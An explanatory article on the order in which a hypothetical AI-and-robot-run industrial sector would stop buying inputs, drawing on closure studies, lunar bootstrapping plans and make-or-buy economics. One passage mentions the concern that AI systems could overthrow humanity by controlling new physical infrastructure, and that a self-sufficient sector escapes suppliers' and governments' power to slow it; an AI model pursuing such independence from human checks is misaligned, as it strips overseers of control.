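# Which bought-in inputs an automated industrial sector would learn to make first

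## An automated sector that still buys some of its inputs

An automated industrial sector is a hypothetical group of mines, factories and power plants that is run by AI systems and robots and reinvests most of its output in its own growth. Its robots would build machine tools, the machine tools would cut parts for motors, and the motors would go into more robots. Researchers who study the economics of advanced AI are interested in it because a shortage of workers limits how fast ordinary industry can expand, and this sector would build robots to do the work. Nobody has built such a sector. The first one would probably make only some of what it needs and buy the rest from the human-run economy.

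In a small version of such a sector, robots might run a row of machine shops, two motor plants and a solar field on one site. Most of what they produce stays there as new robots, lathes and solar panels. The site can't make computer chips, ball bearings or solvents, so trucks deliver them every day and leave with motors and machined parts for outside customers. These sales pay for the bought-in inputs, but they leave fewer motors for building new robots.

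In what order would the site start making these things instead of buying them, and how long would it be before it needed no trucks?

Fast growth would soon raise the question of whether the sector could keep buying its inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the sector doubles in size every year and starts out using 1% of the world's ball bearings, while bearing makers' output stays constant. After seven years, the sector would need more bearings than the world produces. Bearing makers would have to expand far faster than ordinary industries do, or the sector would have to slow to their pace or find a way to make bearings or do without them.

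### Where the idea comes from

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They argue that once AI can do the work that people do, robot factories can build more and better robot factories, which build more again. They divide the process into three stages.

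In the stage Davidson and Hadshar call AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI systems tell them how. Workers might wear a phone with a camera and a microphone and get advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who move into manual jobs. The factor of three is the least certain, because it assumes the average firm can reach the level of today's top firms, and some of those owe their position to advantages that others can't copy by following good advice, such as a location or a patent.

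The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots and other machines take over the physical work as well. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage for a while. By the end of this stage, machines can do every economic task, including making more machines, and the stock of robots might at first double in about a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. The reasoning is that small objects take less time to make than large ones. Fruit flies, for example, have simple brains and can double their numbers in days.

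A sector that still buys some of its inputs belongs to the transition into the second stage, which Davidson and Hadshar discuss only briefly. In their full automation, machines already do everything, so by definition the sector no longer buys inputs. They mention that people will help build the early robots and that existing plant will switch to robot production. They also acknowledge that their longer extrapolation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which could hold back growth if it got cheaper more slowly than robots do. A chip plant or a bearing factory could easily be that kind of bottleneck.

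Davidson and Hadshar describe self-replication as the work of a whole array of machines spread over a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They think a single machine that copies itself, which writing about "self-replicating robots" tends to suggest, is unlikely. If they are right, self-replication is a matter of degree. The array must buy any part that none of its factories makes, and the list of those parts can shrink one item at a time.

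Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) models a sector that needs neither human labour nor anything from the non-automated economy, and calculates how fast it could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that nothing similar happens today because extra factories would have no workers to staff them, so most investment only replaces what has worn out.

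The number of inputs the sector still buys also affects who has power over it. Forethought gives two reasons to worry about the speed of an industrial explosion: a country that leads in robotics could gain a decisive military advantage, and many of the ways AI systems might overthrow humanity depend on their controlling new physical infrastructure. As long as the sector has to buy its chips or bearings, the sellers and the governments that license their exports can slow it down by refusing, but they lose that power once the sector makes its own.

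### Some terms, and four ways to rank the purchases

A *bought-in input* is anything the automated sector buys from the human-run economy, such as the solvents on the trucks. A *make-or-buy decision* is the choice between making an input and buying it. A robot company makes one when it decides whether to wind its own motors or order them from a supplier.

*Import substitution* means replacing a bought-in input with one's own production. The term comes from the study of developing countries, where the usual case is a country that has imported cotton cloth and then builds its own mills. For the automated sector, the border is the edge of the site, so a chip bought from the next town counts as an import.

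An *input-output table* is a government table of what each industry buys from every other. In Binder's example, the entries for aluminium smelting might show the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal, while the entries for aircraft show how much aluminium goes into planes. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017 and split the economy into 402 industries.

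Such tables are useful here because they show indirect purchases. A motor plant buys copper wire, the wire mill buys electricity, and the power station buys turbines, so a sector that makes motors depends on turbines even if it never orders one. But the entries are in dollars, which don't show how much production depends on an input. A missing part can stop an assembly line whether it is cheap or expensive. The tables also divide the whole economy into 402 industries, so a single row covers many products that differ greatly in how hard they are to make.

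So spending is only one way to rank the shopping list. There are four obvious tests:

- *Cost share* is spending on an input, direct or through other inputs, as a fraction of the cost of new capacity. By this test the sector starts with whatever costs it most.
- *Supply risk* is the chance that sellers will not, or cannot, deliver the quantity that the sector needs. A high risk is a reason to make the input early, even at a loss.
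- *Capital intensity* is the value of the plant that a unit of yearly output requires. Here a high figure is a reason to wait, because the same resources could build more of what the sector already makes.
- *Technical difficulty* is how hard the input is to make at all, including the know-how that people use every day and have never written down.

The tests can disagree because they measure unrelated things. Chips may be a small expense and also the hardest item on the list to make. In Binder's model, robots and chips together are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the growth rate, but this result doesn't show whether the sector could make a chip.

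*Full self-sufficiency* means that the sector can maintain and enlarge itself with no bought-in inputs and no human labour. Both conditions are needed because a site could make all its own parts and still depend on a human repair crew.

### What exists in late 2026

Robots have been building other robots for decades. The best-known case is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controls. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes a FANUC "dark factory" where robots have assembled other robots around the clock since 2001, without lights, heat or human supervision.

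According to its corporate profile, FANUC (2026) makes its robots in automated assembly systems that use many FANUC robots, and the finished machines travel automatically to a test area. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes the other plants. In the plant for servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a motor, robots do every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing. An automated warehouse feeds the lathes that cut motor parts, and robots load and unload them. Robots cast and deburr the metal housings, and wash, mask and paint the parts. FANUC's own injection-moulding machines produce plastic parts for its motors, controls and robots.

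This is a small version of Davidson and Hadshar's array, with several kinds of machine making parts for one another. It can also run unattended for a long time. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) dates unmanned night-time machining to 1980, and gives 2002 as the year in which robot cells made 720 hours (thirty days) of continuous unmanned operation possible. The dark-factory story may well come from this figure. But FANUC mentions these cells in connection with machining, where a robot tends a machine tool, and doesn't claim that the whole process of building a robot can run for thirty days without people.

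People still work in FANUC's factories. They assemble the spindles of its machining centres alongside collaborative robots, which also share the heavy assembly of its moulding machines and wire cutters. The newest motor-parts factory, which FANUC describes as automated from the supply of materials to shipping, has better ventilation than the old ones so that the air is safe for people. The group had 10,113 employees in March 2025, about 60% more than in 2016, while sales in yen rose by about 28%. That count includes engineers, sales staff and more than 2,300 people in service and support, so it doesn't measure the labour that goes into a robot. The service staff look after machines in customers' factories, and a sector that kept its robots for itself would have to do that work too.

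According to FANUC's *Supply Chain*, the company has about 1,100 suppliers, which it calls indispensable. They sell it raw materials, electrical and electronic parts, and mechanical parts, and some do machining and assembly for it. They also sell it some of the equipment, tools and fixtures used in its factories. When parts have run short, FANUC has bought on the open market, switched to alternative parts and changed its production processes. The company has 8.6 megawatts of solar panels but also buys energy, which accounted for about 68,000 tonnes of its carbon dioxide emissions in the year to March 2025.

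FANUC also fails the reinvestment half of the definition. In that same year it spent 40.1 billion yen on capital investment, about 5% of its sales and less than the 46.4 billion it wrote off in depreciation and amortisation. Its robots could build more robot factories, at least in part, but FANUC has no reason to use them that way because customer demand limits how many robots it can sell. An automated sector would be its own main customer. FANUC is therefore good evidence of how far a robot plant can be automated with current technology, but it provides almost no evidence of how fast a sector that reinvested everything would grow.

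The newest plant of this kind opened on 12 September 2026 in Liuzhou, in southern China, where the company UBTECH makes humanoid robots. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives a capacity of 10,000 robots a year, with one coming off the line every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift on each of 208 days, far short of continuous operation. UBTECH describes the arrangement as robots building robots. Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* relays the company's account that its humanoids unload, stack and carry materials, while final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless vehicles and power-assisted lifting equipment. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) adds that people work alongside the machines, that UBTECH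 has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own, and that the 10,000 is a planned figure the plant has yet to prove.

UBTECH's representatives say in Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* that the pace would be impossible without China's subcontractors. Its vice-president Pang Jianxin credits an industrial base that mass-produces gearboxes, sensors and actuators, the units that move a robot's joints. FANUC makes its own servo motors, and the sensors that go into them, in highly automated plants. The two companies need rather similar parts but seem to have made different choices about which to make and which to buy, probably because UBTECH can buy good, cheap actuators nearby. The decision to make a part can therefore depend as much on the outside market as on the nature of the part.

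## Closure: how much of itself an industry can make

FANUC makes its own motors, while UBTECH seems to buy many of the parts that move its robots. Writers on self-replicating machines measure such differences by *closure*, the share a sector makes of everything it needs to reproduce itself.

To reproduce itself, an industry must make its own machines as well as its products. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit with nearly complete closure in the manufacture of cars. The works took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. To reproduce itself, it would also have had to make its own presses, furnaces and lathes.

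What the sector starts from also matters. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, mentions a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into another robot of the same kind. This produces a working copy only because someone delivered a robot that was complete except for the fuse.

### Mass, value and number of parts

Closure by mass is measured by weight, closure by value by cost, and closure by number by how many of the different kinds of part the sector can make. One machine can score very differently on the three measures.

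Machinists have long known that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time. One proposal for a small self-reproducing shop would replace the machinist with AI and robot arms, and shrink the tools to about a fifth of their normal size so that they fit in a shed one metre across. Nobody has built one, but by a rough estimate the shed would weigh 50 kilograms and take five weeks to copy itself. If its inputs follow the proportions in which the American economy uses materials, they would be about 92% steel by weight and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The other 2% would include copper wire, insulation, refractory clay, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, tungsten welding tips, rustproof paint and all the electronics.

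A site that made its own steel and lubricants could therefore supply 98% of a new shed by mass. Its closure by value would be much lower. If, for illustration, a shed costs $20,000 to build and the imported 2%, roughly a kilogram of parts, costs $5,000, closure by value is 75%. Closure by number of different parts might be lower still, because a single motor controller contains dozens of different components, while many of the steel parts are copies of the same few screws and brackets. If 600 of the shed's 1,000 kinds of part came from outside, closure by number would be 40%.

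Conversely, a sector that made its own chips, sensors and bearings but bought steel plate and cement would have high closure by number and low closure by mass.

Most of the detailed studies of closure are about the Moon, where mass is the natural measure because freight is the main expense. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), for example, describes a lunar installation of 37 tons. A six-ton chemical plant would supply mainly aluminium, iron, silicon and oxygen, and from these a machine shop would build another shop, another plant and another mass driver (an electric catapult for launching material) in 90 days. For a sector on Earth, value matters more, since it determines how much the sector has to sell to pay for its inputs. The number of parts shows how many different purchases could stop production if a seller refused, although the count depends on what one calls a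 part, since a circuit board installed as a single part is made from several hundred.

### How the NASA study looked for gaps

Freitas and Gilbreath's team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself out of lunar soil. To do so without help, it would need closure in matter, energy and information, meaning it would have to make its own parts, supply its own power and control its own work.

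The team proposed to look for gaps in a draft design by asking eleven questions. Five are about whether the factory can assemble all its machines, assemble their subassemblies, make the parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. The other six cover transport, checking, storage, repair, computing and power. The team would then ask whether the factory can do each of these things in sufficient quantity, and whether it can do them fast enough. A factory that can wind a motor may still be unable to wind enough motors for a full copy of itself, or may take ten years to do so.

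Wherever the answer is no, the designer adds a machine, allows more time or changes the design. But a new machine has its own parts, which may open new gaps, so the designer has to start again. Once no gaps remain, the designer does another round to remove machines the factory doesn't need. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, where correcting one number changes the letters and makes other counts wrong. The NASA team called its procedure workable in theory but cumbersome.

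According to Freitas and Gilbreath, whether the process ever finishes depends on how many new kinds of part each kind requires. Suppose the draft has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each one requires, on average, half a new kind. The first round adds 500, the next 250, and the total approaches 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total approaches 10,000. If it is one or more, the list never ends. The existing industrial economy, with people in it, makes all its own machines, so the list must be finite at that scale. But the team didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

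*Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory has to make every tool it uses to make its parts, so standardisation is essential. A designer who accepts four sizes of machine screw needs far fewer dies and gauges than one who picks the best screw for every joint. Standard parts will often be heavier or less efficient than specialised ones, but the sector accepts this to shorten the list of things it must make.

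The team's clearest numbers are for chemical elements. It calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to get each element in one kilogram of product. This is the element's share of the product divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction the factory extracts, which the team put at 93%. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. For a kilogram of product that is 30% iron and 1% copper, the factory would need about 2.4 kilograms of soil for the iron and about 750 kilograms for the copper. With 14 kilograms of soil, it would get all the iron but less than 2% of the copper. If the other elements were common in the soil, it would still have 99% of the product by mass.

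Freitas and Gilbreath report three estimates of the soil needed for full closure, each based on a different list of the elements a factory contains. The 84 elements that American industry uses require 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, a shorter list of 28 requires 1,631, and the 18 in the team's own factory design require 45. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms is enough for more than 90% closure, so the last tenth requires roughly ten to a thousand times as much raw material as the rest. The team concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the remainder as "vitamins", named after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts but can't make. It listed microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely vitamins.

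These ratios wouldn't apply to a site on Earth, where copper ore is far richer than lunar soil. They also cover only elements, and a factory can have all the silicon it needs without being able to make a chip. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains, so a new factory that tried to copy such machines would spend much of its effort to get a few ounces of chips.

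Needing heavy equipment to make light parts is a problem on Earth as well as on the Moon. In both places, a sector can also redesign its machines to do without an input instead of making or buying it. In the lunar case, cutting the list of elements from 84 to 18 reduced the soil required from 2,984 kilograms to 45.

### From whole machines to chips in seven generations

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) agree that nearly full closure is "vastly easier" than full closure, because making chips and other electronics takes heavy, advanced equipment. But they still aim for full closure eventually. They would land a set of machines that can't copy itself, use it to build cruder machines from lunar materials, and improve the industry with each generation.

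| Generation | New abilities on the Moon | Electronics from Earth | Target share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines | – |
| 2.0 | Crude machines with a larger output | Electronics boxes | – |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals, simple electronic components | Electronics boxes | – |
| 3.0 | Larger chemical plants, circuit boards, chassis | Chips | 90% |
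| 4.0 | Lithography machines | Chips | 95% |
| 5.0 | Chips, robots for export | The last few items | 99% |
| 6.0 | Everything | Nothing | 100% |

The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell machine, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth. The alloys it makes are so poor that second-generation machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Their electronics still come from Earth, in finished boxes that the robots only have to install. Generation 2.5 can make resistors and capacitors, though not small or efficient ones. By generation 3.0, the industry builds the circuit boards and buys only the chips.

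Before it can make chips, the industry needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and these need dust-free buildings. Generation 3.0 therefore makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment. The lithography machines run on chips from Earth, and local chip production begins only once they are running. Robots arrive complete at first. From the third generation, the industry makes their structures on the Moon and imports their cameras, computers, motors and sensors from Earth.

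Metzger and colleagues calculate that, with machines working at half their maximum average rate, this could take as little as 12 tonnes of landed hardware over about 20 years and leave an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. At the full rate, 41 tonnes of landed hardware would grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots.

The figures depend heavily on a few assumptions. The model assumes that generations are two years apart and that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, whereas commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, one generation could take ten years to build the next, although casting many of the parts would help. The model also assumes sunlight 70% of the time, and a fall to 40% cuts growth by more than a factor of ten. If robot assembly takes three times as long, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes, unless the whole programme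 slows down to match. The calculation leaves out the costs of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

For the order of import substitution, it matters more that the electronics targets are inputs to the model. Metzger and colleagues chose targets of 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, then calculated how much hardware Earth would have to send if the industry met them, so the model can't show that an industry of this size could build a lithography machine by its fourth generation. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, calls the modelling simplistic and warns that it could prove far too simple if hardware failed with nobody there to repair it. He would rather start the industry beside a crewed outpost, so it wouldn't be fully self-sufficient at first.

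### What a small probe would bring

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, consider a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that would mine asteroids and build copies of itself. They similarly sort its components into those it should bring from Earth and those it should replicate.

The probe would bring its computers, chips, sensors, radios and solar cells, the optics and lasers for its printers and some propulsion systems, and the wiring and electrical parts of its actuators. It would make its structures, brackets, connectors and antennas, and the mechanical parts of its mining, printing and propulsion equipment. In the design's mass breakdown, the replicated modules weigh 47 kilograms and the others 23, so closure by mass is roughly 70%. A probe like this can make only a limited number of copies, because it runs out of the parts it brought.

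Borgue and Hein think the probe could in theory make every component. But they argue that printers for solar cells and electronics are complex and weigh more than 100 kilograms, compared with five kilograms for the metal printer they choose, so the probe would need a much larger mining and manufacturing system just to copy such a printer.

Under the lunar plan, the industry makes solar cells in its first generation, while the probe brings them from Earth. The cells are equally hard to make in both plans, so technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The lunar solar-cell machine weighs 169 kilograms without its electronics, a small part of a 7.7-tonne set but more than twice the weight of the entire probe. So as a sector grows, it can start making inputs that it was right to buy when it was small. Both plans call for making a robot's mechanical structure before the electrical actuators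 that move it.

### Why a small import share still matters

Suppose an automated sector worth $100 billion doubles every year and has an import share of 2%. In the first year it adds $100 billion of capacity and spends $2 billion on bought-in inputs. In the second year it adds $200 billion and spends $4 billion. If it cuts the import share to 1% from the second year on, it spends $2 billion that year and reaches $4 billion in the third year instead. Halving the import share therefore delays the rise in import spending by one doubling of the sector, which in this example takes one year.

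To keep its total imports constant, the sector has to halve its import share every time it doubles in size, and to eliminate them it has to cut the share to zero. Cutting the share from *a* to *b* offsets log₂(*a*/*b*) doublings. Freitas and Merkle cite the point that 96% closure means importing 25 times less material than a project that ships everything. This is a large reduction for a factory of fixed size, but a growing factory would cancel it out in fewer than five doublings.

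In the lunar plan, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7-tonne set, or 5%. If later machines needed electronics in the same proportion, making 90% of them locally would cut electronics imports from 5% of new mass to 0.5%. The industry's output could then double a little over three times before electronics imports returned to their original mass. Raising the local share from 90% to 95% would allow one more doubling, and raising it from 95% to 99% would allow another 2.3. In the version where the industry never makes chips, Metzger and colleagues find that the mass of hardware it needs from Earth grows exponentially.

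On Earth, the sector can keep importing as its import bill doubles each year, because its output doubles too and the bill stays at 2% of its investment. But its customers have to buy twice as much from it each year, and its suppliers have to be able to sell it twice as much. If it already takes everything its suppliers can spare, and they expand by 10% a year while the sector doubles, its import share has to fall by 45% a year, from 2% to about 0.1% in five years, or the sector has to grow more slowly.

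The total can also hide which input will run short first. A sector might halve its import share by making its own steel while its chip purchases keep doubling as before. The money saved on steel would help it pay for chips, but it wouldn't help the chip makers expand.

### Can a closed core separate from the economy?

Many estimates of what AI could do for the economy assume that automating a share *x* of the work can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *x*). If machines take over 90% of the work, everyone can move to the remaining 10% and do at most ten times as much of it. On this view, the rest of the economy would soon limit how fast an automated sector could grow.

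The case against applying this ceiling to an automated sector is that each industry draws on its own set of suppliers, so a group of industries can grow without the others if it needs little from them. Ten times as much mining and machine-building doesn't require ten times as much corn or legal work. A group that made machine tools, wire, sheet metal and motors could keep expanding while hospitals and law firms stayed the same size, as long as it could trade for the few things it couldn't make, such as semiconductors.

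Sceptics reply that the graph is too densely connected to cut. Almost everything is within about three steps of steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples. An independent industrial site in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all of these at close to the prices elsewhere. It would then be at least as large as a big country's economy and contain most of the same industries, so the ceiling would apply there too.

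Defenders of the graph argument concede that a closed core would be very large, and that the ceiling holds until the supply chains begin to close. But they expect the core to be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which makes consumer goods. They also point out that the strongest link between today's industries is human labour, which robots would replace.

The direction of the links between industries matters more here than the number of steps between them. Dishwasher factories need steel, but a steelworks doesn't need dishwashers. The density of the graph is therefore good reason to think that the core must include steel, concrete and copper wire, but not that it must include everything made from them. It is harder to establish what making these staples requires, including furnace linings, electrodes, valves, control systems, and the machines that make each of these. The NASA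 team asked whether such a parts list converges, and nobody has worked through the list for a modern industrial core.

Requiring the sector to make every input at a competitive price is also stricter than necessary. While it can still trade, it can buy copper wire that others make more cheaply and put its own machines to better use. It needs its own supply only when buying costs more than making, or when it can no longer buy enough.

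## When making an input pays better than buying it

An automated sector that can still trade has to choose between making and buying for each input separately. Making pays when

*p* > *c* + (*r* + *d*) × *k* + *l*

*p* is the price an outside seller charges for one unit, and *c* is the running cost of making one, including materials, electricity and robot time. *k* is the capital intensity, or the capital needed per unit of yearly output. A mill that costs $1.2 billion and makes a million tonnes of steel a year has a *k* of $1,200 per yearly tonne. Depreciation, *d*, is the fraction of this capital that wears out each year. The learning cost, *l*, is everything the sector spends before it can make the input reliably, including trial runs and scrapped batches, divided by the number of units it goes on to produce.

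The internal return, *r*, is what the sector earns in a year by investing in more of what it already makes. It counts as a cost because machines and money that go into a steel mill can't also go into a motor plant. An ordinary manufacturer might use about 8%. At constant prices, a sector that reinvests everything grows as fast as its internal return. At 70% a year, it doubles in about 16 months, a little slower than Davidson and Hadshar suggest for robots.

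### Steel and gearboxes

All the numbers in this table are invented, and the learning cost is zero.

| | Steel (one tonne) | Gearbox (one unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $800 | $500 |
| Running cost | $550 | $250 |
| Capital per unit of yearly output | $1,200 | $200 |
| Depreciation | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of making at an 8% return | $706 | $286 |
| Cost of making at a 70% return | $1,450 | $410 |
| Return at which making and buying cost the same | 15.8% | 115% |

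At an 8% return, capital and depreciation together cost 13% of $1,200, or $156 a tonne. Running costs bring the total to $706, which is less than the price of buying steel, so the sector should make its own. Gearboxes are also cheaper to make than to buy at this return. At a 70% return, the charge for capital and depreciation on steel rises to $900 a tonne and the total to $1,450, so the sector should buy it. The same charge on a gearbox rises from $36 to $160, but making one costs $410 in total, which is still less than buying it.

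When the sector can earn a 70% return on its capital, it should buy steel even if it is much better at making steel than the outside mills. Even if its robots ran the mill for nothing, the capital charge alone would exceed the price of steel by $100 a tonne. This is a case of comparative advantage, in which a producer can gain by buying something it could make more efficiently than the seller, because its resources are worth more in another use. Spending $1,200 on a steel mill would save the sector $250 a year and lose $60 to wear, a gain of $190. The same $1,200 would build enough plant for six gearboxes a year and gain $1,380. Once the sector made all the gearboxes it needed, it could put the next $1,200 into general expansion and earn $840. When it buys steel, it is in effect using a mill whose owners accept a far lower return.

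The last row of the table ranks the inputs by the return on making them, which is the gap between price and running cost, divided by the capital, minus depreciation. A sector with an internal return of 70% should make gearboxes straight away but buy steel until that return falls below 15.8%, perhaps because it has run short of good sites or ore. Real plants vary widely in cost and in the smallest size that works well, but in general a fast-growing sector should keep buying goods that need a lot of capital to produce, including some that are easy to make.

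The learning cost can reverse the result for gearboxes. Suppose the sector has to spend $45 million before it can make good ones. If that money has to earn 70% a year, like any other investment, it adds $31.5 million to yearly costs. Spread over 100,000 gearboxes a year, that is $315 each, which raises the cost of making one to $725, so a small sector should buy them. At a million gearboxes a year, the learning cost adds only $31.50 to each, and the sector should make them.

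### If the sector can borrow, or pushes up the price

If a sector can borrow only a limited amount at 8%, it should spend the loan on motor plants that earn 70%, even if it could make steel for $706 a tonne. Building a steel mill instead would mean giving up that 70% return. With unlimited credit, the sector would expand everything until new plant earned only 8%, and by then steel would be worth making.

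Banks might lend for a steel mill but not for an untried robot factory, because they could sell the mill if the borrower failed. If they lent 80% of the cost at 8% interest and the sector supplied the rest, the average cost of capital would be 20.4% and making steel would cost $855 a tonne, still more than buying it. If they lent 90%, making steel would cost $780 a tonne, less than buying it, so the sector should make its own.

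Loans also help less when the sector is short of machines rather than money. The sector can borrow money to pay outside contractors to build a mill. But if its own robots have to build the mill, they can't build more robots in the meantime, and the sector forgoes a return of 70% a year whatever interest the bank charges.

The sector's own purchases could also push up the price of steel. Under the simple formula, at a 70% return, the sector should make steel once the price passes $1,450. But a very large buyer should start at a lower price, because buying more raises the price of every tonne it buys. Suppose it buys 10 million tonnes a year at $1,000, and buying another million would raise the price to $1,050. Its bill would rise from $10 billion to $11.55 billion, so the extra steel would cost $1,550 a tonne. Since that is above $1,450, the sector should make that million tonnes itself and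 keep buying the other 10 million.

Other steelmakers will respond to the high price too. At $1,050, an outside mill with the costs in the table would earn about 37% a year, a strong reason to build more. If new mills open quickly, the price will fall again and the sector will have tied up its capital for nothing. A price rise therefore justifies making an input only if outside supply is likely to stay behind demand for years. That seems plausible for a sector that doubles every 16 months. Expensive steel would also raise the cost of every new plant, which would lower the internal return and make a steel mill more attractive by comparison.

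### Why firms make things themselves

What firms make themselves depends on more than production costs. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and in a long contract they often can't specify what they will want later. A firm avoids some of these costs because a manager can tell people what to do. But managing has its own costs, which rise as the firm's activities become more numerous, varied and spread out. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or another firm.

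In the make-or-buy formula, the price should include the cost of contracting, and the running cost should include the cost of managing. Coase also noted that sales taxes, quotas and price controls often apply to trade between firms but not to activity within a firm, which gives firms another reason to make their own inputs.

Coase was explaining the boundary of a firm, but closure depends on the boundary of a sector, which may contain many firms. If an independent company run by AI and robots makes the gearboxes, the robot maker buys them from within the sector, so they aren't imports. Contracting problems affect the sector's import share only when the seller is in the human-run economy.

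Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's ideas from the 1970s onwards, concentrated on suppliers who can exploit a buyer's dependence. Lafontaine and Slade (2007) explain his argument in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, their review of the evidence. The argument begins with investments that are worth much more inside a business relationship than outside it. For example, a gearbox company might install tools that fit only the sector's robots. The sector could choose among several suppliers before then, but switching afterwards would take months of retooling, so the gearbox company can demand a higher price. The company also depends on the sector, because its tools are worth little to anyone else. A contract that covered every possible event would protect both of them, but nobody can write one. Economists call this risk of exploitation the hold-up problem, and Williamson's remedy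 is to bring the work inside the firm.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a rival theory, which implies that taking over a supplier can make things worse. A supplier who owns a plant has good reason to improve it. After a takeover, that person has less to gain from doing so and may invest less. On this view, the buyer should leave the plant with the supplier when the supplier's investments matter most.

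George Stigler (1951) argued in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* that young industries make many of their own inputs because nobody else does. As an industry grows, it buys enough of each input to support specialists, who can make it more cheaply. Early cotton mills, for instance, built and repaired their machinery in their own shops, and machine-building later became a separate industry. When an industry declines, its suppliers decline too, and the surviving firms have to make the inputs themselves again.

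If Stigler is right, rapid growth should lead the sector to buy more kinds of input, at least from specialists who can keep up. His best figures are weak evidence for the general trend. Among American companies with several plants, the share in which one plant supplied another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937, but Stigler acknowledged that such companies may still have produced a growing share of output. A more vivid example is Birmingham's gun trade around 1860, where the master gun-maker often had no workshop and bought barrels, locks and triggers from separate makers in the same district. UBTECH similarly depends on nearby makers of gearboxes and actuators. Stigler also warned that small economies that copied American factories would lack the network of supporting industries those factories relied on. A sector that stopped trading early would have the same difficulty.

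Stigler made an exception for sellers who restrict supply. After German coal producers formed a cartel in 1893 and raised prices, steel companies that had bought their fuel began to acquire mines. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld 2002) examines Stigler's theory with a mathematical model. The theory holds in the model when new suppliers can enter freely and firms compete, but when entry is restricted or suppliers collude, firms make more of their own inputs as the market grows. A fast-growing sector's decision to make or buy bearings or steel therefore depends heavily on whether new producers can enter those businesses.

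### What car makers chose to make

In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, Monteverde and Teece (1982) tested the hold-up argument on components used by General Motors and Ford. They reasoned that a supplier who helps develop a part gains knowledge that its rivals lack, at the car maker's expense, and so becomes hard to replace. They used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how a component's features affected the chance that it was made in-house. Components were more likely to be made in-house if they took more engineering effort to design or were specific to one car maker, and both effects were statistically significant.

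Monteverde and Teece stress in their conclusion that this kind of know-how can't pass from one supplier to another "like a book of blueprints" (reproduced in Acquisition Talk, *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022). They add that GM and Ford also preferred to make parts whose design they had to coordinate closely with the rest of the car.

The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that suppliers would have exploited the car makers. Lafontaine and Slade point out that engineering effort can measure the complexity of a part as well as the know-how behind it. The difference matters for an automated sector because better contracts might deal with complexity but wouldn't give the sector a supplier's know-how. Van Biesebroeck criticises testing one theory at a time, because other theories can make the opposite prediction about the same parts.

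Walker and Weber studied make-or-buy decisions in one division of an American car company. The difference between the buyer's and the supplier's production costs predicted the decisions better than anything else they measured, including competition among suppliers and uncertainty about volumes. The study covers only one division, but its finding is a good reason to begin with the cost formula and treat hold-up as a correction to it.

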